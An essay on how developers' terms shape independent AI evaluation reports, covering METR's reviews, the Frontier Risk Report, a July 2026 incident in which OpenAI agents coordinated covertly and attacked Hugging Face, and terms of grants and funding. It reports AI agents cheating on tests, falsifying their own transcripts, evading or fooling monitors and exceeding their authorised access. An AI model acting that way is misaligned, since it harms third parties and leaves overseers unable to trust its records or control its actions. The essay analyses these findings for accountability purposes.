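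Anthropic had a veto but let METR publish serious criticism of its reasoning. This is good evidence that a veto need not suppress criticism, but METR had still agreed that the risk was very low. A review that called the risk high would have been a much harder test of Anthropic's restraint. Anthropic had also let METR say publicly, from start to finish, that the review was under way. If Anthropic had vetoed the review, people would have noticed that it never appeared and asked why. Developers give up very little by allowing this kind of disclosure, and it makes a veto much harder to use.

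### How METR produced the Frontier Risk Report

Later in May 2026, METR published its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The report examines whether the companies' internal AI agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concludes that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but could not have made it highly robust against the companies' efforts to stop it.

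Each company first gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited written reasoning. The company also answered questions about what the models could do, how its staff used and monitored them, and how fast they were improving. METR then wrote a private report for each company, which let the company see how METR had interpreted its information before there was any public text to dispute.

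Next, each company decided which of its non-public facts METR could disclose. It could have a fact removed or reported without identifying the company. METR then wrote the public report, and its agreements gave the companies no right to approve it.

METR sent the companies a draft one week before the planned publication date and told them it was giving notice, not asking for approval. It made minor edits in response to their comments, to correct errors or add information.

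Suppose that one company's private report records that its monitoring system missed 40 of 100 simulated attacks. Because the company can approve facts but not METR's published report, it can forbid METR to print those numbers, or insist that METR attribute them to "one participant", but it cannot stop METR from writing that monitoring at these companies is unreliable. If the 40 missed attacks were METR's main reason for thinking so, however, the published sentence would have little visible support, and the company could call it speculation.

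METR therefore opened the report with a redaction summary statement, in which an evaluator states publicly whether anything removed from a text mattered to its conclusions. METR stated that, except where the report noted otherwise, no company had redacted anything else that METR considered important. Readers who trust METR can conclude that the redactions don't hide a fact that would overturn the report's conclusions. They can't tell from the statement how much the companies removed, and they have to rely on METR's judgment of what was important.

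The companies did allow some unfavorable findings to be published. A METR researcher spent three weeks at Anthropic acting as a misbehaving model to test the software that monitors the company's agents. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the researcher disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort, though the monitors would have caught the attempt almost at once if they had also been reading the researcher's notes. METR included findings from this exercise in the Frontier Risk Report and named Anthropic.

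### What METR admits it left out

METR described the new terms as a meaningful improvement but warned that it had not designed the pilot to provide robust accountability. It also gave readers reasons to be cautious.

METR acknowledged that companies redacted "a number of interesting pieces of color" that supported its main claims, and that it did not qualify its summary statement or mark where they had been removed. It noted a redaction only if it considered the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. It also set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions, partly because it needs good relationships with the companies.

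METR also admitted that it had sometimes held back unflattering claims that were "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to the main assessment. It tried not to invite obvious comparisons between companies on capabilities or safety.

METR stood by its conclusions despite the redactions. By its own account, the redacted details supported claims that it made anyway, and the claims it held back were weak and peripheral. If that is accurate, restoring everything would make the report more vivid and perhaps more embarrassing, but would not change the assessment of rogue deployments.

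This is a reasonable defence of the report's conclusions, but a weaker defence of the overall impression it leaves. Any careful editor would cut a claim that is both poorly supported and unimportant to the conclusions, but METR doesn't tell readers that it was equally strict when such claims flattered a company. If it cut ten doubtful criticisms and kept ten doubtful compliments, the companies would look better than they should, even if every sentence about risk were sound.

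METR's decision to avoid comparing companies has a similar drawback. A customer or regulator may care more about which company monitors its agents worst than about the average across all four. But METR had a practical reason to avoid comparisons, since a company that expects to come last in a published ranking has little incentive to take part.

METR's progress report to supporters the following month left out most of these cautions. It calls the Frontier Risk Report the most rigorous independent assessment of its kind to date and mentions neither the redactions nor the companies' right to leave. It does link to the full report, and updates for supporters are seldom the place for caveats, but evaluators also have reasons to present their work favourably.

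### How silent exit changes what readers see

Until a company approved some of its non-public information for the report, it could leave the pilot for any reason without the public learning that it had taken part. METR wrote the private reports before the companies approved any disclosures, so a company could read METR's assessment of it before deciding whether to stay.

Suppose eight firms join a study of this kind, and two of them have serious safety problems. If all eight stay, the public report will show serious problems at two of eight firms, or 25%. If one of those two leaves after reading its private report, the public report will show serious problems at one of seven, or about 14%, without any false statements or redactions.

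| Who leaves | Firms in the public report | Firms with serious problems |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 8 | 2 (25%) |
| One firm with serious problems | 7 | 1 (14%) |
| Both firms with serious problems | 6 | 0 (0%) |
| One firm without serious problems | 7 | 2 (29%) |

A firm that has just read an alarming private report has a reason to leave that other firms don't, so departures will tend to make the industry look safer than it is. If firms left only because their staff were too busy, the published share would be too high about as often as too low.

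The evaluator could correct much of this by publishing the number of firms that started. A reader who knows that eight firms started, seven finished and one of the seven had serious problems can work out that the true figure is either one or two in eight. The evaluator would not have to name the firm that left, but with so few leading developers, people would soon guess which one it was.

METR offered the option of a silent exit because it needed good relationships with the companies. A better argument for the option is that some firms might otherwise never join. If both of the firms with problems had refused to take part without it, readers would have seen a report on six firms with no serious problems, which is worse than the report on seven. A right to leave may bring in nervous firms, and some of them will stay after reading their private reports. Nobody knows how large this effect is,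 and METR's pilot can't measure it.

The option to leave may also affect what the remaining firms let evaluators publish. As long as a firm can leave, an evaluator that contests one redaction risks losing everything the firm has provided. This could be part of why METR contested so few redactions, although METR attributes its high bar for doing so to working relationships in general.

If a fifth company left the Frontier Risk Report, the damage is probably limited. METR named the four companies and did not estimate what share of the industry has serious problems, so a departure would not make its findings about those four false. But a reader can't infer anything from a company's absence, because the company may have declined, left after reading its private report, or never been asked. METR's secrecy rules would help conceal a departure. *How we protect confidential information* (2026) explains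 that only the researchers directly involved know which developer's unreleased model METR is studying.

### Approval returns in June 2026

Five weeks after the Frontier Risk Report, METR published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under a standard non-disclosure agreement. OpenAI's communications and legal staff again had to review and approve the text. METR could freely publish anything that depended only on information that had since become public. METR acknowledged that OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, and told readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

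METR also reported an informal understanding that OpenAI would check only for confidential information and intellectual property, and wrote that it had not changed its conclusions or tone. The published text partly supports this. It reports that METR caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating on its tests more often than any public model it had evaluated with the same software. The cheating made the main result almost meaningless, because the length of task the model could complete half the time was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success.

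But the report also contains a reassuring argument that rests partly on what OpenAI chose to share. OpenAI had told METR about incidents in which the model misbehaved inside the company, and METR took OpenAI's ability to catch them as a sign that it would also catch something worse. Another evaluator might have concluded from the same incidents that OpenAI was losing control of its models. OpenAI could have blocked that conclusion if it depended on non-public details, but would have had no reason to block a reassuring one. There is no sign that this influenced METR's conclusion.

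The table compares the terms METR has disclosed. If a report covers only one company, that company's refusal to approve it has much the same effect as withdrawing, so the last column counts refusal as a form of withdrawal.

| METR report | Who could approve the text? | Redaction | Did the company see a draft? | How could a company withdraw? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, August 2025 | OpenAI | METR removed three kinds of material | Yes | By refusing approval |
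| gpt-oss, October 2025 | OpenAI | METR removed one reference at OpenAI's request | Yes | By refusing approval |
| Anthropic sabotage report, October 2025 | Anthropic reviewed it, on the understanding that it would check for leaks | None | Yes | METR mentions no specific term |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | OpenAI | Possible through the approval process | Yes | By refusing approval |
| Anthropic automated research section, May 2026 | Anthropic, through a general veto | Allowed, but Anthropic made none | Yes, over three weeks before publication | By using its veto, though METR could reveal that the review existed |
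| Frontier Risk Report, May 2026 | No company | Each company, for its own non-public information | Yes, one week before publication | Silently, until it approved information for the report |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | OpenAI | Possible through the approval process | Yes | By refusing approval, but only for parts that depended on non-public information |

The companies gave up the most control over the one report that covered several of them. This may be a coincidence, but a plausible explanation is that, with approval rights, each of the four companies could have demanded changes to the shared text and delayed the report for the other three. A developer that deals with an evaluator alone does not have this reason to give up its approval right.

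### METR's work since September 2026

METR later evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 before its release in September, and in October and November it reviewed two sections of Anthropic's August risk report. It also ran a second risk assessment exercise between August and October, and it has published an assessment of how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic. In October, one employee each from METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents and found several new weaknesses.

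METR's *Updates* gives the subject of most of these projects in a line or two but omits their publication terms. The entries show that both companies still invite METR to look for faults, but not whether Anthropic has given up its general veto. OpenAI told Reuters in October that it redacts confidential information and does not seek approval over full reports, which would be better terms than METR accepted from it in June.

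METR now keeps a page of principles for working with AI companies on projects that the public might rely on to understand risks. In other documents, it commits to disclosing in its assessments any conflict of interest it has not been able to remove, and says it wants companies to review its work only for redactions. It also wants clearer standards than the Frontier Risk Report had for what a company must show the assessor and the public.

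An evaluator's position also depends on who asks for the review. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body outside the company's management that helps choose its board, may request an external review of the company's risk reports. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz noted that the trust had not requested one for the August report and thought it should at least do so next time. A reviewer who answered to the trust would have less reason to worry about whether Anthropic's managers would invite them back.

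### Other evaluators

Apollo Research has the right to explain publicly the limits of its embedded assessment at OpenAI, which would have been useful to METR in earlier years. METR has often disclosed the limits of its own assessments too, but some of the contract excerpts OpenAI has published treat the agreement's terms as confidential, so an evaluator is safer with an explicit right to disclose such limits.

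Developers' terms can also keep evaluators from sharing findings with each other. During the 2025 sabotage review, METR needed Anthropic's permission to talk to Apollo about what Apollo had seen when it tested an early version of Opus 4, and Anthropic gave it. Without that permission, two organisations studying the same model for similar dangers could not have shared their evidence or warned each other about mistakes.

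OpenAI lists Irregular's report on GPT-5 among those published under its approval process, so OpenAI had a say over the text. It is less clear whether Irregular removed anything. In METR's case, readers learned this in detail from a reply on a forum.

The UK AI Security Institute tests advanced models for the British government, and METR counts it as both a partner and a donor. Neither its ties to METR nor its government status shows whether a developer can edit the institute's own reports. A developer that voluntarily provides an unreleased model can set conditions even for a government evaluator.

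Google has accepted a restriction that protects the evaluator's secrets rather than the developer's. It ran a pilot with AVERI, an auditing organisation that Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI, launched in January 2026. In a post quoted in MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), three Google DeepMind employees write that Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts. They expect this to matter most for cybersecurity tests and tests by governments. A developer that never sees the prompts cannot train its model on them, so the evaluator can reuse them on the next model. The developer also cannot respond to a critical report by disputing individual prompts, although it may fairly complain that it cannot check their quality.

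## How can a sponsor shape a report that it allows to appear?

A sponsor may choose a report's questions, supply its evidence and comment on its drafts before allowing it to appear. Outsiders can rarely tell how this changed the report. An investigation at OpenAI in the summer of 2026 is an exception because the investigators described the terms they worked under and dated each round of drafting.

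In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of its AI agents when about 1,200 of them began exchanging messages through an unauthorised channel. About 700 of these agents then took part in an attack that broke into Hugging Face's systems.

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* on 26 August 2026, the same day that OpenAI published its own report.

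### The terms of the investigation

On 29 July the investigators and OpenAI agreed on seven questions: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the test contributed to their behaviour. OpenAI set the period as 26 June to 13 July, and everything else was out of scope.

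The investigators expected to spend two days on OpenAI's premises, but OpenAI invited them back twice and they spent six. They took no payment, but they used OpenAI's models free of charge and valued this support at about $400,000.

Shortly before the agreement, METR listed what a thorough investigation of such an incident would need. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* summarises the list, which is a useful standard for comparison.

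| What METR said a thorough investigation needs | What OpenAI provided |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved | Use of GPT-5.6 Sol, but not of the research model behind about 95% of the agents |
| Complete transcripts | About 1,300 transcripts, covering a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the main message board from 7 to 13 July |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations in some depth with nine researchers |
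| Searches of the training data | None, because the agreement excluded questions about training |
| Weeks or months | Six days on the premises, and four weeks from agreement to publication |

METR had also said that a narrower first investigation could give the public basic facts sooner. That fairly describes the investigation it carried out, and the word "brief" in the report's title reflects this.

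### Which questions the agreement left out

Six of the seven questions resemble ones that METR had already proposed. OpenAI asked for the seventh, which was whether the benchmark (the standard set of tasks that the agents were attempting) had contributed to the agents' behavior. The answer was that it had. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of its target programs cannot be broken into in the intended way, and agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat.

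The investigators could not study how training had produced agents that would respond like this. One researcher pointed out to them that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain why they followed requests from agents they had never dealt with before, but following this up was out of scope. So someone who reads only the seven answers learns a good deal about how the test provoked the agents but very little about how OpenAI's training had made them respond that way. There is no evidence that OpenAI wanted this result. It has real secrets to protect in how it trains models, and it published its own account of the training causes. Still, adding one question and omitting another can shift responsibility without anyone altering a finding.

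The agreement also did not cover whether the incident was part of a broader pattern. OpenAI's own report calls the incident "an outlier scenario involving a rare and unexpected confluence of events", meaning impossible tasks, very persistent agents and messages that drew other agents in. That combination may well have been rare, but the behaviour was more common. OpenAI itself reports that agents had been leaving each other messages during training since May, and The Decoder notes that METR's Frontier Risk Report had documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions. The investigators had no mandate to weigh this evidence, so OpenAI, the company responsible for the incident, published the only assessment that day of how unusual it was.

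OpenAI's safeguards and its response to the incident were also out of scope. According to OpenAI, a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June. Staff traced the activity to a test in which agents were using an improvised message board, and advised that there was no need to stop the test. This happened within the agreed dates, but the investigators' account of key events skips from 26 June to 4 July. The account accurately records what the agents did, but omits that people at OpenAI could have intervened two weeks before the attack. Readers can learn this only because OpenAI disclosed it.

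### How the dates affect the findings

OpenAI said it chose 26 June as the start date because a model first gained administrator access that day to the system the agents were using to communicate, and 13 July as the end date because the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place then. The transcripts supported the end date, but confirming the start date was outside the investigators' scope. Nearly everything they read dated from 7 July or later.

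The end date matters more to what readers will conclude. A report that stops on 13 July is mainly about harm to another company, whereas one that continued to 19 July would also have covered how agents gained extensive control over parts of OpenAI's own infrastructure between those dates.

The end date also limits one of the report's more reassuring findings. Agents tried to erase parts of their past records, and Wijk and colleagues saw no sign that any had succeeded by 13 July. They add in a footnote that they cannot rule out success after that date, when the agents had more access. A hurried reader may overlook the date and conclude that the agents simply failed.

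### How the evidence changed between visits

On the first visit, the investigators started with about 80 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and written reasoning. They asked for more and received about 200, along with a full copy of the main message board, which arrived late on the last day. OpenAI had assembled these transcripts by searching for signs of intrusion, so they were not a representative sample of the agents' behavior.

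On 3 August the investigators proposed a broader set of data, but were willing to proceed without it if they could clearly describe the gaps. OpenAI chose this option, saying that collecting everything would take much more time. It invited them back to work on the data they already had.

During that second visit, they tested how complete their data was by drawing 100 messages at random. Fifteen concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and only three of those had an author who appeared in their transcripts. They therefore warned in the draft they submitted on 7 August that they probably had a minority of the relevant activity. OpenAI repeated the test on about 300 messages, put the share at roughly 30%, and offered them a third visit with about 1,200 transcripts, some of which they had already seen.

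The investigators did not learn until this third visit that agents had succeeded in falsifying parts of their own transcripts. They eventually found false entries in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, though all the cases they saw were small tests. If OpenAI had published the investigators' second draft without removing anything, the report would have been honest and would have clearly warned about missing data, but it would have left out one of the most important things that happened.

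The right to disclose limitations seems to have given the evaluators leverage here, which they would not have had if they had been required to keep quiet about gaps in their data. OpenAI could publish a report stating that most of the evidence was missing, or supply more evidence and wait. Wijk and colleagues write that OpenAI arranged the third visit to address the limitations they had noted.

### How the sponsor's models became part of the method

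The investigators could not run the research model that drove the attack. OpenAI told them that it had deactivated and encrypted the model and that its own researchers could not use it either. This is a reasonable precaution with a model that has just attacked another company, but it also prevented the investigators from rerunning the test with only solvable tasks to see whether the agents would still misbehave. They could report what the agents wrote about their reasons, which readers may mistake for experimental evidence of what caused the misbehavior.

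The investigators' dependence on free model use is harder to see. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, far more than three people could read in six days, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading. OpenAI raised their usage limit from 40 million tokens a minute on the first visit to 400 million on the third. Without this help, the investigators could not have done a comparable investigation in the time available.

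But GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models under investigation and accounted for about 5% of the agents. Wijk and colleagues found that it made errors and often uncritically adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code, with a harmless-sounding description. The model's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators had a second instance review the case, and it suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, partly because other agents on the message board had approved the change.

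A sponsor can affect a report's results without reading a draft if it supplies the research instrument and its product is also the subject. Because they relied on the model's analysis, the investigators warned that their anecdotes might be too charitable to the agents, or might exaggerate how impressive and coordinated the agents were. They found no specific case of the model lying in its analysis but were not confident that they would have noticed one. Such bias could arise without OpenAI intending it.

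### What OpenAI could remove

OpenAI could redact any non-public information, but the investigators had secured the right to describe the scope and terms of their work at a high level. When OpenAI removed something, the two sides tried to agree on wording to mark the gap. According to a redaction summary at the top of the report, no unmarked removals were important to the conclusions. The marked redactions mostly protect intellectual property, such as how OpenAI trained and used the research model.

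Even a marked redaction can leave readers unable to check a number. The investigators estimated that resets of the agents' computing environments had wiped out 7.5% of the agents' running time after they found the message board. They thought this overstated the lost activity, which they put at 3% to 4%. OpenAI redacted their reasons for the lower figure, so readers can't check the adjustment, though the figure is probably about right because it fits the results of another method the investigators used.

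OpenAI also limited direct quotation. The investigators' private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning, and OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version. The investigators chose which 30 to keep and paraphrased others, with clear labels. The paraphrased passages lose some of their force. One agent's reaction to finding the message board is quoted, beginning "OH MY GOD!", while several similar outbursts appear only as "[excitement]".

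In at least one case the limit removed evidence altogether. An agent had reasoned about whether it could use a falsified record to pass the test. The passage was not among the 30, and the investigators were too unsure of its meaning to paraphrase it, so readers saw neither the original nor a paraphrase. A limit like this tends to remove ambiguous evidence first, which is the evidence readers most need to see in the original. OpenAI may have had a good reason for the limit, since a large sample of raw reasoning could help rivals work out how it trains its models.

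### Edits to tone and emphasis

OpenAI sent comments on 2, 12 and 20 August, and its final redactions and edits on 24 August. In response to its feedback, the investigators made corrections and changed the report's "structure, emphasis, clarity, and tone", but they do not list the changes.

Some of the comments were probably useful. The investigators had written their first draft in a few days about systems they didn't know, and for two visits they mistook the name of the most important agent for the name of a project phase. Comments on clarity could also have helped, because the subject is very hard to follow.

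Edits to emphasis and tone can lead to selective framing. Suppose a draft had opened with the fact that over 90% of the agents on the message board during the attack quickly joined in, and a later version had opened with the impossible tasks in the benchmark. Both openings would be accurate, but the change would shift the apparent problem from the agents to the test. Nothing suggests that OpenAI asked for this change, but readers can't tell whether it asked for a similar one.

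The redaction summary statement does not help with this, because it covers missing information, not wording. METR was at least able to say that it had not changed the tone of its June report on GPT-5.6 Sol. In August the investigators stood by their findings but could not say the same about tone, and their worry about discouraging future investigations had influenced the editing. METR could have let readers judge the edits by publishing an early draft with the secrets removed, as it had published its original reviews of Anthropic's risk reports.

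### OpenAI's report of the same day

OpenAI received several drafts of the investigators' report and used their work in its own analysis. The investigators did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and checking its claims was outside the scope of their work. OpenAI could therefore write its account knowing what the investigators would say, but they could not respond to that account.

The two reports agree on most of the events but differ in places that matter.

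| Subject | The investigators | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Why agents attacked Hugging Face | Mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, so that they could fool it | To find solutions to their tasks |
| Falsified records | About 7% of transcripts contain false entries | No observed attempt affected the logs that its graders or monitors see |
| Causes in training | Out of scope | Training had sometimes rewarded cheating and probing for weaknesses |
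| Whether safeguards on released products would have helped | Out of scope, though filters would probably have blocked many of the actions | Preliminary tests found a reduction of more than 100 times in the tendency to compromise infrastructure |

The investigators used their report to publicly correct the sponsor's account of the agents' motive. The agents had worked out how to generate the answers within hours, and they spent most of their later effort making the answers look honestly earned. For anyone who relies on automated checks, this is more worrying than stealing the answers. The investigators explained this to Forlini (2026), who adopted their account of the motive in her Fortune article, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*.

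The two statements about falsified records are harder to reconcile. Both could be true if OpenAI's graders and monitors read logs that differed from the transcripts OpenAI gave the investigators. But the investigators thought a model checking for cheating would have read a transcript like theirs. They could have asked OpenAI about this if they had seen OpenAI's sentence beforehand.

In its own report, OpenAI disclosed that cheating had increased during the training runs behind the research model, and admitted that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. Because of the limits on scope, readers learn more about the company's failures from OpenAI's report than from the outsiders' report.

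The same limits left OpenAI's most reassuring claims unchecked, including the 100-fold reduction and the claim that its present monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Both claims concern what would have happened under other conditions, where a company can most easily be optimistic. In its introduction, OpenAI says that METR and Redwood will publish an independent report, but doesn't mention that OpenAI could redact it. Readers who see both reports may assume that METR and Redwood had checked these claims.

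### Was the investigation independent?

Critics said the investigation was not independent. OpenAI had set its limits, could remove text from the report, and could choose not to invite the investigators back or give them free model use again. Some critics praised the investigators' work and objected only to OpenAI taking credit for independent scrutiny. Others thought the investigators should have withdrawn publicly when they could not examine how the agents began to cooperate. One wanted outsiders to have the powers of an official accident investigator.

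The report contains strong evidence that OpenAI acted in good faith in this case. OpenAI extended the investigators' access twice, and the second extension led them to the falsified transcripts. A company that mainly wanted a harmless report would have stopped after the second draft. OpenAI's own test also confirmed that the data it had first supplied was badly incomplete. However, the decision to extend access was still OpenAI's alone.

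The investigators also published the limits, and their critics rely almost entirely on facts that the investigators disclosed. The disclosure reached beyond specialists, since Forlini told Fortune's readers that OpenAI had restricted the dates. It is weakest on the edits, which the investigators describe in only a few words.

The report also contains findings that OpenAI cannot have welcomed. Wijk and colleagues write that agents joined the attack although they realised it was out of scope and unethical, and that GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI offers to the public, cooperated extensively in activity it knew to be unwanted. These findings are weaker evidence of the report's independence than they seem, because OpenAI had admitted the breach in July and described the message board at a conference in early August, so it could no longer have hidden the main facts. The finding about falsified transcripts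 is better evidence, because it was new and it complicates OpenAI's own account.

The call to withdraw is less persuasive. If the investigators had withdrawn, the public would have had only OpenAI's explanation of why its agents attacked Hugging Face, which was probably wrong about the agents' main motive. Publishing was the better choice because the investigators could also publish their terms. If OpenAI had insisted on keeping the terms secret, the critics would have been right that the investigators should withdraw.

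The critics are right that OpenAI controlled too much for the word "independent" to be used without qualification. The investigators reached their own conclusions about the questions they were allowed to ask, but they did not control those questions or the evidence, and they had only partial control over the final wording. OpenAI's limits on the report did not stop METR from discussing the excluded subjects elsewhere. On 30 September, METR published its president Chris Painter's written testimony to the US Senate, which covered the incident and patterns in AI agent risks across the industry.

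## What conditions come with grants and other research funding?

Researchers on a grant usually have more freedom than evaluators under contract, partly because the funder rarely has a launch date to protect. But the funder can usually stop paying, and some funding agreements control whether researchers may say who paid them.

### The terms of one government grant

The Alignment Project is a grant programme that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) leads for a coalition of funders. According to AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025), it had £15 million to award, mostly in grants of £50,000 to £1 million. It has since closed to applications, and AISI's *The Alignment Project* describes a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely, though the institute expects to offer other academic grants. The terms are still worth reading because DSIT, the government department that funds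 AISI, published its standard agreement. Other coalition members may use different terms.

Before a review committee chooses the projects, each shortlisted applicant works with a member of AISI's staff to improve the proposal. AISI keeps this adviser off the final panel, so nobody judges a proposal they helped write. The adviser may still influence which question the researchers ask, because applicants have a financial incentive to take the advice.

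Researchers own what they produce, but the government gets an irrevocable, royalty-free licence to use it in support of other projects, which includes publishing it. The department might therefore be able to publish an awkward result that a team was unwilling to publish.

Ownership also limits what researchers must keep confidential. The agreement defines confidential information broadly enough to include information that the parties develop during the project, but researchers have to keep secret only what belongs to the department, and the results belong to the researchers. Most of the agreement's terms are not confidential either, so researchers can disclose them, whereas an evaluator bound by the broadest of OpenAI's contract excerpts cannot disclose the terms it agreed to.

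The standard agreement's clauses on results, confidentiality and publicity give the department no right to approve a paper. Researchers must acknowledge its support in anything they write or present about the project, and the grant can cover publishing costs. But when applicants asked whether publications would need approval, AISI said any restrictions would depend on the project and the source of the money, and told them to check before releasing results. A project may therefore have restrictions that don't appear in the standard agreement. Companies that took venture capital from the programme instead of a grant might face extra restrictions on commercial or sensitive information.

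The department has much more power over the money. It reviews each grant monthly and normally pays in arrears, after approving a claim. On a one-year project costing £600,000, a university would spend about £50,000 a month and could easily be owed £100,000 at any time. The department can change the scope of the work or the size of the grant on reasonable notice, but the researchers cannot change the funded work. Either side can end the agreement without giving a reason, on 30 working days' notice (about six weeks). This could let the department stop a study before it produces results, but not suppress a finding, because researchers keep their results.

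One clause might affect what researchers are willing to publish. If an employee of the recipient "brings the Authority into disrepute" during the funding period, DSIT can suspend payment, end the grant, or demand full or partial repayment within 30 days. If DSIT thinks the problem can be fixed, it must first give the recipient a chance to fix it. The sentence that mentions disrepute also covers dishonest and negligent acts, so the drafters probably meant misconduct rather than embarrassing findings.

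But a funded team might find that a safeguard AISI had publicly recommended did not work. A cautious university lawyer, worried about repaying £600,000, might then ask the team to soften its press release, even if no one at the department had said anything. A sentence exempting research published in good faith would remove this worry.

The researchers also need the department's permission to accept other money for the same project, and the department can refuse at its sole discretion. This lets the department keep out a funder with an interest in the result, but also makes it harder for the researchers to reduce their dependence on the department.

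### OpenAI's funding of FrontierMath

Epoch AI is a nonprofit that measures trends in AI. In November 2024 it announced FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems that more than 60 mathematicians helped create. The problems were new and unpublished, because a model trained on a problem may reproduce the answer instead of working it out. According to Fortune (2025), models such as GPT-4 and Gemini scored below 2%.

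On 20 December OpenAI announced its o3 model and reported that it scored 25.2% on Epoch's benchmark, where the previous best was 2.0%. In a new version of its paper the same day, Epoch thanked OpenAI for its support in creating the benchmark. The four earlier versions had not mentioned OpenAI.

OpenAI's funding of FrontierMath attracted wide attention in January 2025, after a post on the forum LessWrong, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*. Its author, whom Fortune identified as an Epoch contractor, complained that mathematicians had signed agreements to keep the problems secret without knowing that OpenAI was paying for them. The author had also heard second-hand that OpenAI had the problems and answers.

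Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explained that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned all of them. OpenAI had access to the problems and solutions, except for a set of 50 that Epoch was still finalising, for which it would get only the problems.

OpenAI had no veto over findings, since Epoch could test any company's model on the problems and publish the scores. But Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the company's role publicly. Epoch asked for it before the November announcement, and OpenAI gave it only in time for the launch of o3.

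Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, apologised in a reply to the post. He wrote that the contract had prevented Epoch from disclosing the source of the money and OpenAI's access to the data, and that Epoch should have insisted on being open with the mathematicians. Epoch AI, however, stated that the contract had not prevented it from telling contributors that an AI company was sponsoring the work.

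Both accounts can be true if Epoch was free to mention a company but not to name it, which would fit Besiroglu's statement that Epoch had told some of the mathematicians about funding from an unnamed lab. If so, the contract explains why nobody heard OpenAI's name, but Epoch was at fault for not telling many contributors that any AI company was involved, and it accepted this.

The commission and the Alignment Project grant differ most over whether the public may know who paid.

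| Question | Alignment Project grant from DSIT | OpenAI's commission of FrontierMath |
|---|---|---|
| Who owns the work? | The researchers, with a broad licence to the government | OpenAI |
| What may the researchers publish? | Their results, unless the funder restricts a particular project | Scores for any model, but not the problems or solutions without OpenAI's permission |
| May they name the funder? | They must | Only with OpenAI's permission |

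### How the late disclosure affected trust in the score

The late disclosure did not show that o3's score was wrong. Epoch's lead mathematician thought the score was genuine, but added that Epoch could not vouch for it until it had verified the result. Still, readers had to interpret the score differently. In November, Ars Technica had reported that the problems stayed unpublished so that AI companies could not train on them. Two months later, readers learned that the company reporting the record owned the test, had most of the answers, and had run the test itself.

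Besiroglu wrote that OpenAI had agreed not to train its models on the problems, but the agreement was only verbal. Commenters told Epoch to get it in writing. A mathematician who had contributed problems replied that even a written promise would not be very reassuring, because outsiders might have no way to check it and companies often train on data without noticing.

A promise not to train on the problems also doesn't rule out using them to guide development. Developers can test each change to a model on the benchmark and keep the changes that raise the score. After enough rounds, the model will be partly fitted to the test even if it never trained on the problems. Nobody has shown that OpenAI did this, but other developers did not have the problems, so readers could no longer assume that the companies' scores were comparable.

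People objected for different reasons. Some thought contributors had hoped to help build a warning system for dangerous AI and had instead given a developer a tool for improving its models. One commenter objected only to Epoch's concealment of the money and of OpenAI's access to the solutions. Another agreed that Epoch had made a mistake but still expected the benchmark to do more good than harm by showing the public how fast AI was improving.

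The 50 problems with withheld solutions were meant to provide an independent check. Besiroglu replied as though this set already existed, but the lead mathematician wrote that Epoch was still developing it. The check was therefore not in place when OpenAI announced its score.

Even with a finished set of 50 problems, readers could detect only a large distortion. A model whose true success rate on such problems is 25% will usually score between about 13% and 37% on 50 of them, just by chance. Suppose o3 had scored 25% on the problems whose answers OpenAI had. A score of 8% on equally hard problems whose answers OpenAI did not have would have given readers good reason to distrust the higher figure, but if the second score had been 18%, they could not have told an inflated score from bad luck.

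Epoch AI promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and data access before they took part, and to make both public. It also disclosed that OpenAI had commissioned a further set of harder problems. Epoch's *Funders* now lists every donation of $70,000 or more. In March 2025, the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving granted $70,000 for FrontierMath. It gave Epoch another $22.7 million in October 2026 for general support. General support lets Epoch choose its own projects, so the donor has less say over any one result than a client does, although losing so large a donor would hurt Epoch much more than losing one client.

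A list of donations would not have revealed the FrontierMath arrangement, because OpenAI was buying problems rather than donating. The o3 score needed a one-sentence disclosure beside it that OpenAI had paid for the test, had most of the answers and had run the test itself.

### Refusing payment or charging for the work

METR does not accept compensation for assessing the risks of AI systems, according to its *Featured Research*. Apollo Research, by contrast, generally asks the companies it works for to pay a fair market rate.

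METR can afford to refuse because donors support it generously. In August 2026, it announced that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. Few evaluators could expect to match that. Koivula and Tlaie (2025) argue in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* that philanthropy is too unpredictable to support the whole field.

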